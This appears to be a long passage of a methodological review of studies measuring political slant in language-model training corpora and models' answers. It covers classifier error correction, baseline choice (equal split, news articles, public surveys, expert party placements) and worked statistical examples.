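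The centre article may itself be closer to one side, and a better summary will preserve more of that difference. In a hypothetical case, the centre article has a similarity of 0.80 with the left article and 0.84 with the right one. A model that keeps everything produces a summary with the same gap of 0.04. A model that loses a tenth of the content, and a tenth of the gap with it, produces one with a gap of 0.036. The better summariser then looks 0.004 further right, which is about the size of the differences in the study. Gemini's summaries were the most similar to both sides, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign of quality. Their two similarity scores aren't enough to distinguish the effect of better summarising from a real lean. Subtracting the centre article's own gap for each event would largely separate the two.

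The original dataset had 2,781 events, but nearly two-thirds were dropped because outlets on the left, centre and right had not all covered them. The test therefore excludes any story that only one side covered, so the results are of little use for measuring slant in the selection of news.

A summary can also be equally similar to both sides' articles without being neutral. It might be equally far from both because it left out the disputed part of the story. If one side's coverage is wrong, a summary midway between the two is partly wrong too, and *The Media Bias Detector* (2025) warns that this kind of false balance is hard to spot because it looks like neutrality.

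### One label for every article

In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues also assume that an article from a left-rated outlet is left-leaning. Researchers often make this assumption, including in a check on document counts for Dolma, because labelling a few hundred outlets takes far less work than reading a million articles. Studies that rated individual articles show how often the assumption is wrong.

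Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, recruited 749 people online to rate how positive or negative 10,502 political articles were towards Democrats and towards Republicans. Fifteen American outlets had published the articles in 2013, and raters in the main analysis saw the text but not the outlet's name. About 70% of the New York Times' news articles were neutral, 20% leaned left and 10% leaned right. Labelling them all as left-leaning would be wrong for about 80% of them. In a corpus with 1,000 such articles, that label would produce a left-leaning surplus of 1,000, whereas the article ratings imply a surplus of about 100 (200 left-leaning minus 100 right-leaning).

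Opinion pieces account for much of an outlet's reputation. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), Fox News scored 0.28 for opinion and 0.03 for news. Ad Fontes Media gives extreme articles more weight, which increases the influence of opinion pieces on its ratings. Otero and colleagues attribute the ratings of the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal largely to their opinion sections. A corpus that contains mostly those papers' news pages would therefore get a label based largely on their opinion pages.

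Budak and colleagues' question may make the news look more neutral than it is, since an article could argue for a carbon tax without mentioning either party. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition of slant. Expert raters considered partisan language, political positions and the choice of issues, again without seeing the outlet's name. The researchers then trained a language model on about 3,000 of these ratings and applied it to roughly a million articles from 2019.

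After a correction for disagreement between raters, about 70% of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet. At least half of the articles in both the New York Times and Fox News were moderate or leaned against the outlet's own average. Boxell and colleagues reach a compatible result by studying journalists who changed newspapers. In that group, the outlet explained 20% of the variation in article slant, the journalist explained 8%, and the tendency of like-minded journalists and outlets to end up together explained another 7%. Some of the remainder is measurement error, but an outlet's name is clearly a weak guide to the slant of a single article.

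Outlet labels work better for averages. When Braghieri and colleagues averaged their scores by outlet, the results correlated at 0.87 with an established outlet rating, so the labels are reasonable for ranking outlets or for large random samples of their articles. But training corpora may not be random samples. Extreme articles were four times as likely as moderate ones to circulate widely on Facebook, and some corpora and filters favour pages that people shared on Reddit. If sharing works similarly on Reddit, such a corpus would over-represent an outlet's more slanted articles, and the outlet's label would understate their slant.

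The labels also go out of date. Boxell and colleagues find that American newspapers drifted left between 2013 and 2018, some of them abruptly after the 2016 election. USA Today had about the same slant as the Washington Post in 2013 and about the same slant as the Wall Street Journal after the election. A web archive contains articles from all those years, so one current label can't describe them all.

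### Where a wire baseline works

News agency copy is most useful as a baseline for reports of events. If a corpus and Reuters both describe the same court ruling in the same week, they share a subject, a date and roughly a genre, so a difference in wording is more likely to reflect slant. Reuters is a sensible choice because it ranked ninth from the left among Budak and colleagues' 15 outlets. The comparison still measures slant only relative to Reuters, and repeating it with a second agency would show whether the result depends on one house style.

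Comparing opinion writing with wire copy mostly measures genre, because agencies chiefly publish reports and almost any essay will look slanted beside one. Wire copy is also a poor baseline for historical writing, because agency reporters write on the day, without the later evidence and judgements that fill a historian's account, and old copy follows old style rules. Outside the United States, the rating companies' centre may not match the local political centre. Media Bias/Fact Check says its scale remains tailored mainly to American politics, and a British article in favour of publicly funded health care could look left-leaning on an American scale but be unremarkable in Britain.

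Agency copy can also be useful without being neutral. Budak and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which students rated the slant of AP and Reuters stories, and Baum and Groeling then tracked which ones various outlets chose to publish. Every outlet could choose from the same pool of stories. The same design would suit tests of a training-data filter. If a filter kept 30% of the agency stories favourable to a carbon tax and 20% of unfavourable ones of similar length and date, it would be favouring the pro-tax side even if the agency's own coverage leaned against the tax.

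## Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents in open training corpora

An outlet's name is a poor guide to the slant of a single article, and much of a web corpus doesn't come from news outlets. The alternative is to run a classifier on each document. Ceron and colleagues did this for the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because the training sets are mostly English and don't overlap. They classified about 1.4 million documents from six corpora. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, with ratios ranging from 1.66:1 to 6.28:1.

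### Sampling and sorting the documents

Dolma 3 takes up about four terabytes, too much to classify in full, so the researchers used reservoir sampling. The program fills a reservoir with the first N documents. After that, the kth document enters the reservoir with probability N/k and replaces one chosen at random. After a single pass through the corpus, every document has the same chance of being in the sample. N was 500,000 for Dolma 3 and 200,000 for most of the other corpora.

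The researchers left out subsets of code and mathematics and any documents that a language detector didn't recognise as English, so the percentages describe the English prose in each corpus. In the study's first version, two samples from an earlier version of Dolma gave similar results (4.1% left and 1.5% right in 100,000 documents, and 4.3% and 1.6% in 200,000), so sampling error is a minor problem.

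Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and Gemma's label was used when they disagreed. Two measures of the quality of such labels are precision, the share of documents given a label that fit it, and recall, the share of documents fitting a label that receive it. If a classifier labels 80 documents as left-leaning and 60 of them are, its precision is 75%. If the collection contains 100 left-leaning documents, its recall is 60%.

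The first test used American news articles from 2019, with labels collected by Braghieri and colleagues. Two American students who knew political science rated each article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a third person settled disagreements. Ratings from 3.5 to 4.5 counted as neutral. Labeling articles by outlet would have made a weaker test. In *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (2025), Chun, Choi and Kwon found that existing models tend to identify the news source even when they are trained only to predict bias.

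The second test used 200 documents from Dolma itself. Two annotators marked whether each document supported or opposed eight policies, and the researchers converted their answers into left and right labels. For example, support for environmental protection counted as left and support for law and order as right. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.655 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most about the environment (0.887) and least about restrictive financial policy (0.483).

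| Test | Label | Documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Left | 1,148 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| News articles | Neutral | 1,148 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| News articles | Right | 627 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Dolma documents | Left | 81 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Dolma documents | Right | 64 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In both tests, the classifier missed more of the left-leaning documents than of the right-leaning ones. These figures imply that it found about 1.4 left-leaning news articles for each right-leaning one, while the human raters found 1.8. Among the Dolma documents, it found roughly equal numbers, while the annotators found 1.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The classifier therefore seems to understate how much left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones among texts that clearly take a side.

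### The neutral class

The neutral label covers documents with no political content, such as a hotel review, and political documents without an evident lean. Ceron and colleagues merged the two because even experts struggle to separate them consistently. A description of a country's tax system may be purely informative, but slightly more emphasis on its inefficiencies makes it an argument. When the researchers grouped a sample of neutral documents by topic, most of the groups had little to do with politics. In the first version, these groups included travel, video games and computer security.

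About 6% of the sampled Dolma 3 documents received a left or right label. People who ask how political a corpus is often want this figure, but it would not count an even-handed report on an election.

Because the neutral class is so large, misclassifying a small share of it can change the result. The first version of the study, which used a different classifier, printed five randomly drawn Dolma documents that had been labeled neutral. One is a press release in which the Republican senator James Lankford blames Democrats for inflation, and another urges Oklahomans to speak against the Common Core school standards. Five documents are too few to estimate the error rate, but if 1% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 were right-leaning, the right's share would rise from 2.17% to 3.11%, and the left-to-right ratio would fall from 1.77 to 1.23.

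### Ratios and differences

| Corpus | Use | Left | Right | Ratio | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 1.67 points |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 1.21 points |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 1.75 points |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 2.71 points |
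| SFT mix | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 1.91 points |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, learning from preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 1.46 points |

Ceron and colleagues report the ratios. The last column gives the difference between the two shares, which ranks the corpora differently. The fine-tuning data leans furthest left by ratio, but by difference it is behind the Pile and only slightly ahead of Dolma 3, because so few of its documents lean either way. The ratio describes the balance among documents with a lean, while the difference describes the corpus as a whole. Nobody knows which has more influence on a model, so it seems best to report both.

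The high ratios in the post-training data may also partly reflect safety training. In the first version, prominent topics among the left- and right-leaning post-training documents included gender equality, inclusive education and restrictions on hate speech. A developer who writes a model answer declining to mock a religious group may consider it a safety matter, but a classifier could well label it left-leaning. It is unclear how many of the labelled documents are like this.

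Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3. It has fewer documents that lean left or right, and its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is slightly lower. We would expect a higher ratio if quality filters favoured the left, as the experiment with high-school newspapers gave some reason to suspect. The comparison is only weak evidence about filters, though, because the two collections may also differ in their sources.

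Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also differ in genre. In the earlier Dolma, the main sources of left-leaning text were the Guardian and HuffPost. On the right, online communities and newer sites such as FreeRepublic and Townhall were more prominent than traditional conservative newspapers. Dolmino's right-leaning documents were almost all blog posts. Comparing the number of documents on each side therefore partly compares newspaper articles with blog posts.

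### A ratio of one as the baseline

Ceron and colleagues describe all the corpora as "systematically skewed towards left-leaning content". The word "skewed" requires a baseline, and theirs is a one-to-one ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, although they don't argue that training data ought to reach it. This baseline needs no second dataset and is easy to understand. But the two sides have no particular reason to write equal numbers of web pages, so an equal split is as much a choice as any other baseline.

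The news articles in the first test offer an alternative. Both sets of documents have to be measured the same way, so Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio of 1.77 should be compared with the ratio the same classifier would have found among the articles, about 1.39. Human raters put 1,148 of the full set of 4,434 articles on the left and 627 on the right, a ratio of 1.83. Using that ratio would make Dolma 3 look very slightly to the right of American news, but it would be a mistake to compare a classifier's count with a human one.

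| Baseline | Left-right ratio, same classifier | Dolma 3's log ratio against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.00 | +0.57 |
| American news articles, 2019 | about 1.39 | +0.24 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.27 | −0.25 |
| The Pile | 2.55 | −0.37 |

A positive value means that Dolma 3 leans further left than the baseline. Dolma 3 therefore leans left compared with an equal split, somewhat less so compared with the news articles, and right compared with the corpora used for Falcon 2 and Pythia. The news figure is the least reliable of the four because the articles may not be a random sample of American news.

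The labels have their own baseline, the middle of the students' seven-point scale, which presumably reflects the American political centre in 2019. But much of the web is about other countries. The first version's classifier, for example, labelled a Nigerian group's endorsement of President Muhammadu Buhari as right-leaning, though the endorsement is hard to place on an American scale.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

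If the precision and recall of a classifier are known, a simple formula corrects its counts:

estimated true share = share found × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes wrongly labeled documents, and dividing by recall adds those the classifier missed. Using the precision and recall from the news articles, the left's share of Dolma 3 becomes 3.84 × 0.83 / 0.59 = 5.40%, and the right's becomes 2.17 × 0.80 / 0.75 = 2.31%. The left-to-right ratio rises from 1.77 to about 2.3.

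Ceron and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.73 to 1.82 for the original ratio. The corrected value is far outside this interval because the interval accounts only for sampling error, and would be just as narrow if the classifier had mislabeled many documents.

The correction is only an illustration, though, because precision depends on how common political text is. About 61% of the articles in the news test leaned left or right. The proportion is far smaller on the web, so mislabeled neutral pages can make up many of the documents with a political label, even when the error rate on neutral pages is low.

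The classifier's recall of 0.86 for neutral articles means that it labelled 14% of them left or right. If it did the same with neutral web pages, it would wrongly label about 13% of Dolma 3, more than twice the 6% that it labelled left or right in total. The true error rate on neutral web pages therefore can't be much above 6%, and it is probably much lower, since a page about a video game is easier to recognise as neutral than a report from Congress. Even a low error rate could matter, though, because the wrongly labelled pages could still be a large share of that 6%.

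The table below shows the effect of a hypothetical 2% false-alarm rate. The recall figures come from the news test, and the calculation ignores cases where the classifier confused left and right.

| False alarms on neutral pages | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| 2%, half labelled left and half right | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.0 |
| 2%, divided as with the first version's classifier | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.9 |
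| 2%, all labelled left | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.2 |

The third row uses a division that the researchers published. Their original classifier labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to one. In the sample of 200,000 Dolma documents, it labelled 4.3% as left-leaning and 1.6% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.7 to one. A corpus with hardly any political content could therefore have produced a ratio similar to Dolma's, though this doesn't show that the Dolma labels were false positives.

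The test on Dolma documents can't settle this, because its precision figures cover only documents that the annotators had placed on the left or the right. Neutral pages that the classifier mislabels as left or right therefore don't lower those figures. Having people read a few hundred documents drawn at random from each of the classifier's three labels would measure the errors on the actual mixture of web pages. Until someone does that, the left's lead in Dolma 3 seems fairly likely, since it appears in every row of the table, but its size is very uncertain.

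Ceron and colleagues also checked the direction of their result against outlet ratings. Between 80% and 86% of the documents they could match to a rated outlet came from left-leaning outlets. But their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the share would have been 79% if every outlet had contributed equally. The check mostly reflects the make-up of the list and adds little to the evidence from the classifier.

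### Why the ratios fell between versions

The first version of the study, from September 2025, reported that left-leaning documents were roughly three to twelve times as common as right-leaning ones. The latest range is 1.66 to 6.28 times. The older figure of twelve times came from a different classifier (a compressed form of Llama 3.1 70B) and different data, from OLMo 2.

The published counts aren't enough to tell how much of the drop came from each change, because no corpus has counts from both classifiers. The first version covers only OLMo 2's data, while the latest range comes from the data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. An intermediate version doesn't help, because its counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile are the same as the latest ones.

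On the news test, the old classifier had a recall of 0.66 for both sides, while the new one has 0.59 for the left and 0.75 for the right. Ignoring false alarms, that change alone would lower the left-to-right ratio by about a fifth on identical documents. The new classifier therefore probably accounts for some of the drop, and the corpora may have changed less than the headline figures suggest. Running the new classifier on a sample of the OLMo 2 data would settle the matter with little effort.

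### The correlation with models' answers

The researchers then asked whether the models take the same sides as their training data. They put 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires to each model, 2,160 times each, and scored its stance on eight policy issues from −1 (consistent opposition) to +1 (consistent support). For the data, GPT-5.4 mini labelled which documents supported or opposed each policy, and the score was

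stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

Model scores and data scores had a correlation of 0.88 across the eight issues. The correlation was already strong in most of the base models, so post-training alone can't explain it.

With only eight issues, the usual 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The correlation also depends on how the issues are worded. Some are left-leaning policies, such as expanded social welfare, and others are right-leaning, such as restrictive migration policy. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to have positive scores on the first group and negative scores on the second, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

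An invented example shows how much the wording of the issues can affect the correlation. Suppose a corpus scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on four left-leaning policies and −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.8 on four right-leaning ones. A model scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on the first four and −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 and −0.5 on the rest. The correlation is 0.94. Rewording the four right-leaning policies as their opposites, such as "restrictive migration policy" as "open migration policy", reverses the sign of their scores. The views are unchanged, but the correlation becomes −1, because the model now scores highest on the issues where the corpus scores lowest. The real data may not behave like this, but a correlation with every issue worded in the same political direction would be more informative.

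Even a well-established correlation between training data and a model's answers would not show that the data caused them. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge this, although in the first version of their paper they also wrote of "compelling evidence" that training data shapes models' behaviour. The pretraining corpora take very similar stances, so a model's answers would probably correlate even with a corpus it was not trained on. A causal test would train otherwise identical models on corpora that differed only in their political mix. Pretraining is expensive, and researchers more often alter a finished model with further training.

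### Fifteen topics in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) analyzes C4, a web corpus behind Google's T5 and several later models. The study covers documents on 15 contested topics rather than a sample of the whole corpus. The C4 text leaned left on social and cultural topics such as gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, and was fairly balanced on economic ones. You, Lee and colleagues found the documents with keywords and search queries, and had ChatGPT and Claude label them while playing several personas, according to the page that accompanies their code, *Political Bias Detection in Language Models* (2026).

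The study's statistics test the equal-split baseline more carefully than a simple ratio does. An ordinary significance test can show that a topic is unbalanced, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that it is balanced. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, then checks whether the difference is reliably smaller. Suppose the margin is five percentage points either side of 50%, and 520 of 1,000 documents with a lean are on the left. The 90% interval runs from 49.4% to 54.6%, which is within the margin, so the topic counts as balanced. With 52 out of 100, the interval runs from about 44% to 60%, and there are too few documents to tell whether the topic is balanced. The margin is still a judgement about how much imbalance to tolerate, but readers can see it.

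Selecting documents by keyword can make a balanced corpus look slanted, a problem that random sampling avoids. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents that favour legal abortion and 1,000 that oppose it, and the phrase "abortion rights" appears in 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. A search for the phrase returns 600 documents on one side and 300 on the other, even though the corpus is balanced. How much this affected the C4 results depends on the keywords, and a list that included the terms each side prefers would reduce the effect. The social topics seem more susceptible than the economic ones, because names such as "LGBTQ rights" are closer to one side's vocabulary than "taxation" is.

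In *From Data to Model in Bias*, You and colleagues fine-tuned models on differently slanted sets of text and then gave them political-compass questions. They present the results as evidence that slant in a web corpus can carry over into a model's answers. This is closer to a causal test than a correlation is, since the researchers changed the data themselves. But fine-tuning concentrates slanted text at the end of training. In pretraining, such documents would be scattered among many more neutral ones, and their effect could be much weaker.

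The two studies also appear to disagree about economics. In the first version of their study, Ceron and colleagues found that the pretraining data leaned strongly against liberal economic policy, meaning freer markets, whereas the C4 study found rough balance on economic topics. The studies used different corpora and classifiers, but their definitions may matter just as much, because "liberal economic policy" covers many questions and C4's economic topics are narrower. A document that criticises a company's treatment of its workers might count as opposing free markets in Ceron and colleagues' study but not match any of the C4 study's keywords.

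## Surveys of the public, expert surveys and party positions

Unlike an equal split between left and right, a survey baseline is based on what people believe. Xu and colleagues used one to study whether models resemble their training data more than they resemble people. For 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, they measured support for the Court's ruling in five corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile), in the answers of eight models, among survey respondents and among the justices.

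The survey answers come from *A decade-long longitudinal survey* (2022), by the political scientists Jessee, Malhotra and Sen. In 2010, 2020 and 2021, they picked the 10 to 12 most prominent cases before the Court and asked Americans about the policy at stake, leaving out the legal reasoning. Each question offered two answers and received responses from at least 1,500 people.

### From search terms to a stance score

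To find relevant documents, Xu and colleagues searched each corpus for a few terms per case, usually two for the subject and the names of the two sides. For *Baze v. Rees*, the terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". The names make the search more precise but skew the results towards text by lawyers, journalists and campaigners who follow the Court. The researchers kept only documents of fewer than 4,000 words, which left between 57 and 2,005 documents per case in Dolma.

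Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly supportive), or marked it as unrelated. The researchers averaged the ratings for each case and converted the average into a probability of support. On a sample of documents, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a person's, nearly as high as the 0.76 between two people who rated 20 documents.

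Some of the averages still look wrong. In two cases about access to Donald Trump's financial records, Dolma's documents averaged 1.56 and 1.51, or about 14% and 13% support if 1 means none and 5 means complete support. About 30% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats agreed with those rulings. Web text seems unlikely to have been so far to the right of Republicans. The labelling model may have scored criticism of Trump as opposition to the rulings.

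To measure the models' own views, the researchers asked each model every question in six forms and collected five answers to each form. They measured a model's support for a ruling as the share of these 30 answers that agreed with the Court.

### Four baselines for one case

In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court considered whether a state could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and sided with the diocese by five votes to four. The 96 Dolma documents on the case averaged 3.57, or about 64% on the same conversion.

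| Baseline | Agree with the Court | Dolma minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 53.6% | +11 points |
| Republicans | 77.4% | −13 points |
| Democrats | 29.0% | +35 points |
| Justices | 55.6% | +9 points |

Agreeing with the Court was the conservative position here, so a plus sign means Dolma is to the right of the baseline. Dolma is to the right of the public, the Democrats and the justices, and to the left of the Republicans.

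Comparing an average rating with a share of people is imprecise, because a score of 64% could mean that most documents fully supported the ruling and the rest opposed it, or that nearly all of them supported it mildly. But an error in Dolma's score would change all four differences equally and leave the 48-point gap between the Republican and Democratic baselines unchanged. The justices are a coarse baseline, since a single vote changes it by 11 points.

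### Comparing two correlations

Xu and colleagues calculated how strongly each model's support for the rulings correlated with each baseline across the 32 cases, rather than subtracting one percentage from another. OLMo-Instruct had a correlation of 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus it was trained on, and OLMo-SFT had one of 0.57. Only Llama 3 70B and T0, an older model, had a significant correlation with any group of respondents.

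GPT-4o's answers also correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, even though OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the model was trained on. This complicates the idea that models reflect their own training data. The three corpora contain similar positions, as do those that Ceron and colleagues studied, so a correlation with one of them is poor evidence that a model's views came from it.

Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats. To find out whether that difference could be due to chance, the researchers used the Williams test. An ordinary test for two correlations assumes that they come from separate data, whereas these two share the model's answers and the same 32 cases. The Williams statistic allows for the overlap:

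t = (a − b) × √{ (n − 1)(1 + c) / [ 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (1 − c)³(a + b)²/4 ] }

K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc

Here a is the model's correlation with RedPajama, b is its correlation with Democrats, c is the correlation between RedPajama and Democrats, and n is the number of cases. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 + a instead of 1 + c, probably a misprint.) With 32 cases, t must exceed about 2.05 to be significant at the 5% level.

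If we assume c is 0.3, t is only 0.28, and even if c is 0.9, t is only 0.71. The difference is therefore far from significant, as Xu and colleagues found. With c at 0.3, the model's correlation with Democrats would have to fall to about 0.14 to differ significantly from 0.53. With 32 cases, the test can distinguish a strong correlation from a very weak one, but not much more.

The test is better than simply picking the largest correlation. T0, for example, correlated significantly only with the public, but the test found no significant difference between that correlation and those with Democrats or with any corpus.

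A correlation also ignores differences in level. In this invented example, both models differ from the public by 20 points on every case:

| | Case 1, liberal ruling | Case 2, conservative ruling | Case 3, liberal ruling | Case 4, conservative ruling | Correlation with public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | |
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 80% | 50% | 0.12 |

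Two models can be equally far from public opinion but correlate with it very differently. If Model A's support for the Court's rulings is always 20 points higher than the public's, its support correlates perfectly with the public's. If Model B is always 20 points to the left of the public, its support for the rulings may barely correlate with the public's. A weak correlation, like those Xu and colleagues report for most models, doesn't show how far a model is from the public or in which direction. An average signed difference, with every ruling coded as liberal or conservative, would show both.

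### Models beside survey respondents

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel to language models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). According to Barmettler, they found that training on human feedback shifted models towards the opinions of liberal and higher-income Americans.

They compared the answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Suppose the public splits 50-30-20 over three ordered answers and a model splits 30-30-40. Moving 20% of the answers by two steps makes them match, so the distance is 0.4. Unlike a correlation, this distance reflects differences in level. But it has no sign, so a model that split 70-30-0 would also be 0.4 from the public, despite differing in the opposite direction.

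Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, also used a Pew survey, from 2021. They asked an early version of GPT-4 to answer 19 questions as an average American would, 200 times. They then compared its answers with those of real average Americans by regressing each set on the answers of left-wing Americans. The slope was 0.752 for the model's answers and 0.447 for the real averages. They conclude that the model's "average American" is too left-wing.

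The slopes suggest this, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Their standard errors are 0.164 and 0.070, so if the slopes were independent, their difference would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. Both regressions use the same questions, so the slopes aren't independent, and a proper test would have to account for that.

Using correlation instead of slope also reverses the order, placing real Americans closer to the left than the model. The regressions explain 53.8% of the variation in the model's answers and 63.4% of the variation in the real averages, which correspond to correlations of 0.73 and 0.80 with left-wing Americans. The model's slope is steeper partly because its answers vary more from question to question. A model asked to answer as an average American may also do so inaccurately, which is a different problem from leaning left when it answers without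 an assigned persona.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares 43 recent models with legislators, justices and voters. Most models were relatively moderate compared with members of Congress, and nearly all were to the left of the Supreme Court's moderate conservatives. The models looked much further left when compared with voters. On 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, every model was on the Democratic side. Even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

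This contrast can't be attributed entirely to the change of baseline, because the tasks also differed: the models voted on bills, ruled on cases and answered poll questions. In the voter comparison, about half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, but a model can score this way while agreeing with most strong Democrats on every question. If 80% of strong Democrats give the liberal answer to each of six questions on an issue, the average strong Democrat gives 4.8 liberal answers. A model that always gives the majority Democratic answer gives six, so it scores to the left of the average strong Democrat.

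The same paper disagrees with Xu and colleagues about where a model's politics come from. It compares three models before and after post-training. The base versions were mostly near the centre of the voter scale, and the tuned versions were close to strong Democrats. Xu and colleagues emphasise pretraining data and cite earlier research that found only a small shift from post-training. But they tested only tuned models, so they can't tell at which stage the resemblance to the corpora arose. They found no correlation with OLMo's post-training data, though its two datasets had relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the 32 cases. Asking base models the court questions would be a better check.

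### Who answered, and when

Researchers define "Democrats" and "the left" differently from study to study. Jessee and colleagues count anyone who leans towards the Democratic Party as a Democrat. Motoki and colleagues define left-wing Americans as those who rate Joe Biden at 70 or more out of 100 and Donald Trump at 15 or less, which selects a more committed group. A model could match one group and be well to the right of the other.

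The survey responses on ten of the 32 court cases date from 2010, while Xu and colleagues collected GPT-4o's answers in November 2024, and the corpora contain text from many different years. If opinion on a case changed in between, that change would appear as a difference between people and models.

The Court itself is a moving baseline. In *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2026), the researchers extended their annual surveys to 2025. To put justices and the public on one scale, they estimate the probability that person i supports the Court's majority in case j as

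P = Φ(βⱼxᵢ − αⱼ)

where xᵢ is the person's position from left to right, αⱼ and βⱼ describe the case, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Because both groups answer questions about the same cases, the method is like comparing students who have taken the same exam.

The Court was significantly to the right of the average American in 2021, 2022 and 2024, but not in 2020, 2023 or 2025. Its median justice was the same from 2021 onwards. The justices may have moderated after a public backlash, or they may have heard a different mix of cases. Either way, a model that always matched the average American would look left of the Court in 2022 and about level with it in 2023.

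The researchers also set the average respondent to zero in every year. This suits their question of how far the Court is from the public, but it would hide any movement in the public as a whole.

All of these surveys are American. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, and any of three corpora they checked. They suspect that text in other languages gave it a different mix of views. In countries with many parties, researchers more often compare models with the parties' positions, which they frequently take from experts.

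### How experts place parties

In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists rate the positions of parties in their own country. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 609 experts on 279 parties in 31 countries. Experts place each party's leadership on scales from 0 to 10, and a party's position is the average of its experts' ratings. One scale runs from economic left to economic right. Another, called GAL-TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian views to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones.

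The Manifesto Project's coders divide each party's election manifesto into short statements and assign each statement to a policy category, such as welfare expansion or law and order. The standard score is the percentage of statements in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones. A manifesto with 30% right-wing statements and 20% left-wing ones scores +10. A score of zero means an equal number of each, and a manifesto that mostly discusses technology and administration will score close to zero whatever the party's politics.

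Expert surveys and manifesto data can be used to check each other. *Reliability and validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill expert surveys* (2010) compares the experts' placements of parties with the manifesto data and with other expert surveys. However, the two sources measure different things, because experts can take account of what a party does in office, while a manifesto records what the party chose to emphasise before an election.

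Experts may also use the scale differently from country to country. To test this, the survey's organisers asked experts in Europe, the Americas, Australia and Israel to place the same three imaginary parties. One wants government to redistribute wealth and regulate business, one wants small government and low taxes, and one supports welfare policies within a market economy. *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports that only eight of the 682 experts who answered put the parties in the wrong order.

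The experts agreed less about exact positions. North American experts, especially those in the United States, placed the centre party considerably further left than experts elsewhere did. Danish experts placed the small-government party further right than others did, perhaps because Denmark has a generous welfare state. A party that an American expert places at 4 may therefore be more right-wing than one that a European expert places at 4.

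De la Cerda and colleagues correct for this with a model in which an expert's rating r of a party at position x is

r = s + w·x + error

where s is the expert's tendency to place every party too far in one direction, and w is how much the expert stretches or compresses the scale. The imaginary parties make it possible to estimate both, because their x is the same for everyone.

The corrected positions correlate at 0.992 with the raw ones, and the researchers conclude that experts understand the scale in broadly the same way across countries. That is fair for the dataset as a whole, but very few of its 434 parties are American, so a substantial error in placing the Republicans and Democrats would hardly lower the correlation. The corrected positions are much safer for comparing the United States with one European country.

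### Placing models among the parties

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, placed language models on the Chapel Hill scales. They asked mostly small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. Because parties had voted on the same motions, the researchers estimated a formula relating the parties' votes to the experts' placements of them, then applied it to the models' votes.

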